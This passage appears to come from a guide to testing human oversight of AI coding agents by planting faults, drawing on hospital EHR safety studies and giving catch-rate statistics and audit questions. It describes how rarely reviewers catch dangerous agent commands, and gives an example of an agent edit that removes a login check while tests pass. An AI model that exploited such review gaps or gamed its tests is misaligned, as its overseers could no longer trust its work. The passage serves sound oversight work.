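Holmgren and Bates (2021), in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, examined how hospitals responded to their results. In 2017, hospitals that scored at least 50% received the top public rating, and those just below received a lower one. Hospitals just above and just below 50% were otherwise similar, so comparing them gives a fair idea of the rating's effect. Over the next year, those just below improved by 8.4 percentage points more than those just above, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 16.8. Holmgren and Bates found no sign that they did this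 by adding unnecessary alerts. The clear gains were in basic checks, such as those for drug interactions, which are probably easier to switch on than warnings that depend on a patient's diagnosis or test results.

Some hospitals removed the dangerous option altogether. Co and colleagues give the example of vincristine, a drug that can kill if injected into the spine. Some hospitals let prescribers order it only for injection or infusion into a vein.

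Classen and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals with higher scores on the Leapfrog test had fewer preventable drug injuries. But the test measures only whether a warning appears, so a hospital could get a perfect score even if its doctors dismissed every warning.

*Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 116 trainee doctors, who each had ten minutes to review the record of a simulated intensive care patient. Each record contained 14 safety problems, such as an antibiotic dose that was wrong for the patient's kidney function. The trainees found about 39% of them. A researcher then showed each trainee what they had missed and where in the EHR to find it. When 25 of the trainees reviewed a different patient's record at least a week later, their average rose from 40% to 63%. No comparison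 group took the second test without the coaching, so some of the gain may have come from knowing what kind of exercise it was.

### Planting faults in an agent's work

These tests suggest a procedure that a company could use on its own reviewers. No study has tested the whole of it with agents.

1. Choose faults that matter. Start with past incidents and near misses, and write down what counts as catching each one. The login company should include an edit that deletes the expired-login check while all the tests pass. It should also keep the mix of easy and hard faults the same from one test to the next, or the catch rate may change only because the faults did.
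2. Plant them safely. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test did nothing when testers approved them. Wyatt, Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors*, tested clinicians in a separate copy of the EHR called the "Playground". For code, someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted faults, and the release software should refuse any version that still contains one.
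3. Hide the timing. Tell reviewers that tests will happen, but not when. If the agent makes 60 edits a day, five planted faults a month amount to about one edit in 240.
4. Measure the catch rate and the time to action. A fault counts as caught only if somebody stopped or repaired it before the deadline. Leaving a comment is not enough. Report the share caught in time alongside the average time, because an average that leaves out the missed faults will make the team look fast.
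5. Include clean cases, and count how often reviewers reject them.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the agent's model, the monitor, the display or the team. Classen and colleagues recommend that hospitals test at least once a year or after upgrades.

The fifth step is necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a timed browser game in which people approve or block an agent's commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one routine command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time.

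A company can plant a fault in the reviewer's queue to test only the reviewer, or in the agent's work to test the monitor and every later step. If it plants 30 faults in the agent's work, the monitor might flag 24 for review. Reviewers might then open 20 of those, recognise 16 as faults and stop 15 in time. These results would show that the monitor and the reviewers' judgement both need attention, and that late responses are a smaller problem.

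### What 15 out of 30 can establish

Catching 15 of 30 faults gives a catch rate of 50%, but a second set of 30 would probably give a different result. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of faults)

For 15 of 30, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or 18 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 32% and 68%. Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6% plus or minus 2 points.

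| Faults caught | Catch rate | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 of 30 | 50% | ±18 points |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | ±10 points |
| 200 of 400 | 50% | ±5 points |
| 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% | ±2 points |

The company needs four times as many faults to halve the margin. The formula assumes the results are independent, so the margin is too narrow if one reviewer handled most of the faults. The formula fails when reviewers catch none or all of the faults, and the 3/*n* rule of thumb applies instead.

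Comparing two tests requires even more faults. If the company improves its display and the team then catches 21 of 30 faults instead of 15, the catch rate rises by 20 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is about 24 points, so the whole increase could be due to chance. To have a good chance of confirming an improvement from 50% to 70%, the company would need about 90 faults in each test. At five faults a month, each test would take 18 months, and the company will probably have changed the agent by then.

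A small test can reveal a serious problem. If reviewers catch three of 30 planted test cases, their true catch rate is very unlikely to be above 30%, and the company should fix the review process before planting more.

A narrow margin of error also doesn't make a test realistic. The 2-point margin around Anthropic's 13.6% accounts only for chance, not for the testers having none of their own work at risk.

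### Objections to planted faults

People who expect a test may look harder than usual. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their catch rate for silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. One said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The scalex.dev game warned players about threats, and about a third of its commands were dangerous. Players caught roughly two-thirds of the dangerous commands, nearly five times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring. The two tests also differed in other ways.

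A company can limit this effect by planting faults rarely and throughout the year, so that reviewers don't associate testing with a particular period. It should also avoid planting a fault just after telling a reviewer about the last one, when the reviewer may be unusually alert. If permanent testing makes reviewers permanently more careful, that is a benefit, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the tests continue.

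Planted faults may also differ from the ones agents make. A developer asked to invent a fault may write a self-contained one, while an agent's real mistake may involve three files and a misunderstanding of the request. Reusing real faults helps, but these are only the faults that somebody eventually noticed. The company should therefore compare its test results with what goes wrong after release. If reviewers catch 80% of planted faults but customers keep reporting faults in changes that reviewers approved, the planted ones are probably too easy.

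The most serious practical risk is that managers use the results to blame individuals. A reviewer who caught two of five planted faults has a catch rate of 40%, with a margin of error of about 43 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rank anyone. A poor display or an impossible workload may also have caused the misses. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may start rejecting sound work, or warn one another when they spot a planted fault.

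Managers should receive results grouped by team and by stage. Each reviewer's individual results should go only to that reviewer, with an explanation of what they missed. Hospitals in the Leapfrog programme improved after public ratings that named the hospitals but not their doctors. The company should also explain the testing programme to staff before it begins, or they may react like the three doctors who withdrew from the covert study of emergency notes.

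The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" in its audit guidance, *Human review*. In these exercises, organisations deliberately give reviewers misleading information to check that the reviewers' input is meaningful. The guidance also expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time, which they should do before testing anyone.

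### A short audit

An auditor who wants to know whether oversight is real should ask for results rather than policies:

- How many planted faults did the team catch in the last six months, out of how many, and with what margin?
- How many clean cases did reviewers reject?
- How many of the catches came before the action was hard to reverse?
- At which stage did most of the missed faults get through, and what has the company changed as a result?
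- When did a reviewer last stop or reverse an agent's action, in a test or for real?
- Which of the agent's work reaches neither a monitor nor a person?
- Has the team repeated the test since the last change of model, monitor or display?
- Who uses each record and each approval, and for what?

Asking the last question will usually turn up something that nobody uses. A company should remove a record or an approval if it has caught no real or planted faults over an agreed period and serves no other purpose that anyone can name. Logs kept for investigation and records required by law have such a purpose.

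This rule needs planted faults because an approval that has caught no real faults may still protect against a rare one. If reviewers reliably catch planted examples of that fault, the company should keep the approval. If they miss the planted ones too, the company should try to repair the approval once and test it again. About 30 planted faults are enough for that decision, because a team that catches none of 30 is probably catching fewer than one in ten.

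Removing an approval step doesn't remove the danger it was meant to prevent, so the company may need to replace the step with another safeguard. Suppose developers at the login company must approve every software package that the agent installs. Over six months, they approve all 30 malicious-looking packages planted as a test, and a clearer prompt makes no difference. The company should then stop asking them and let the agent install only packages from a list that its security team has checked.
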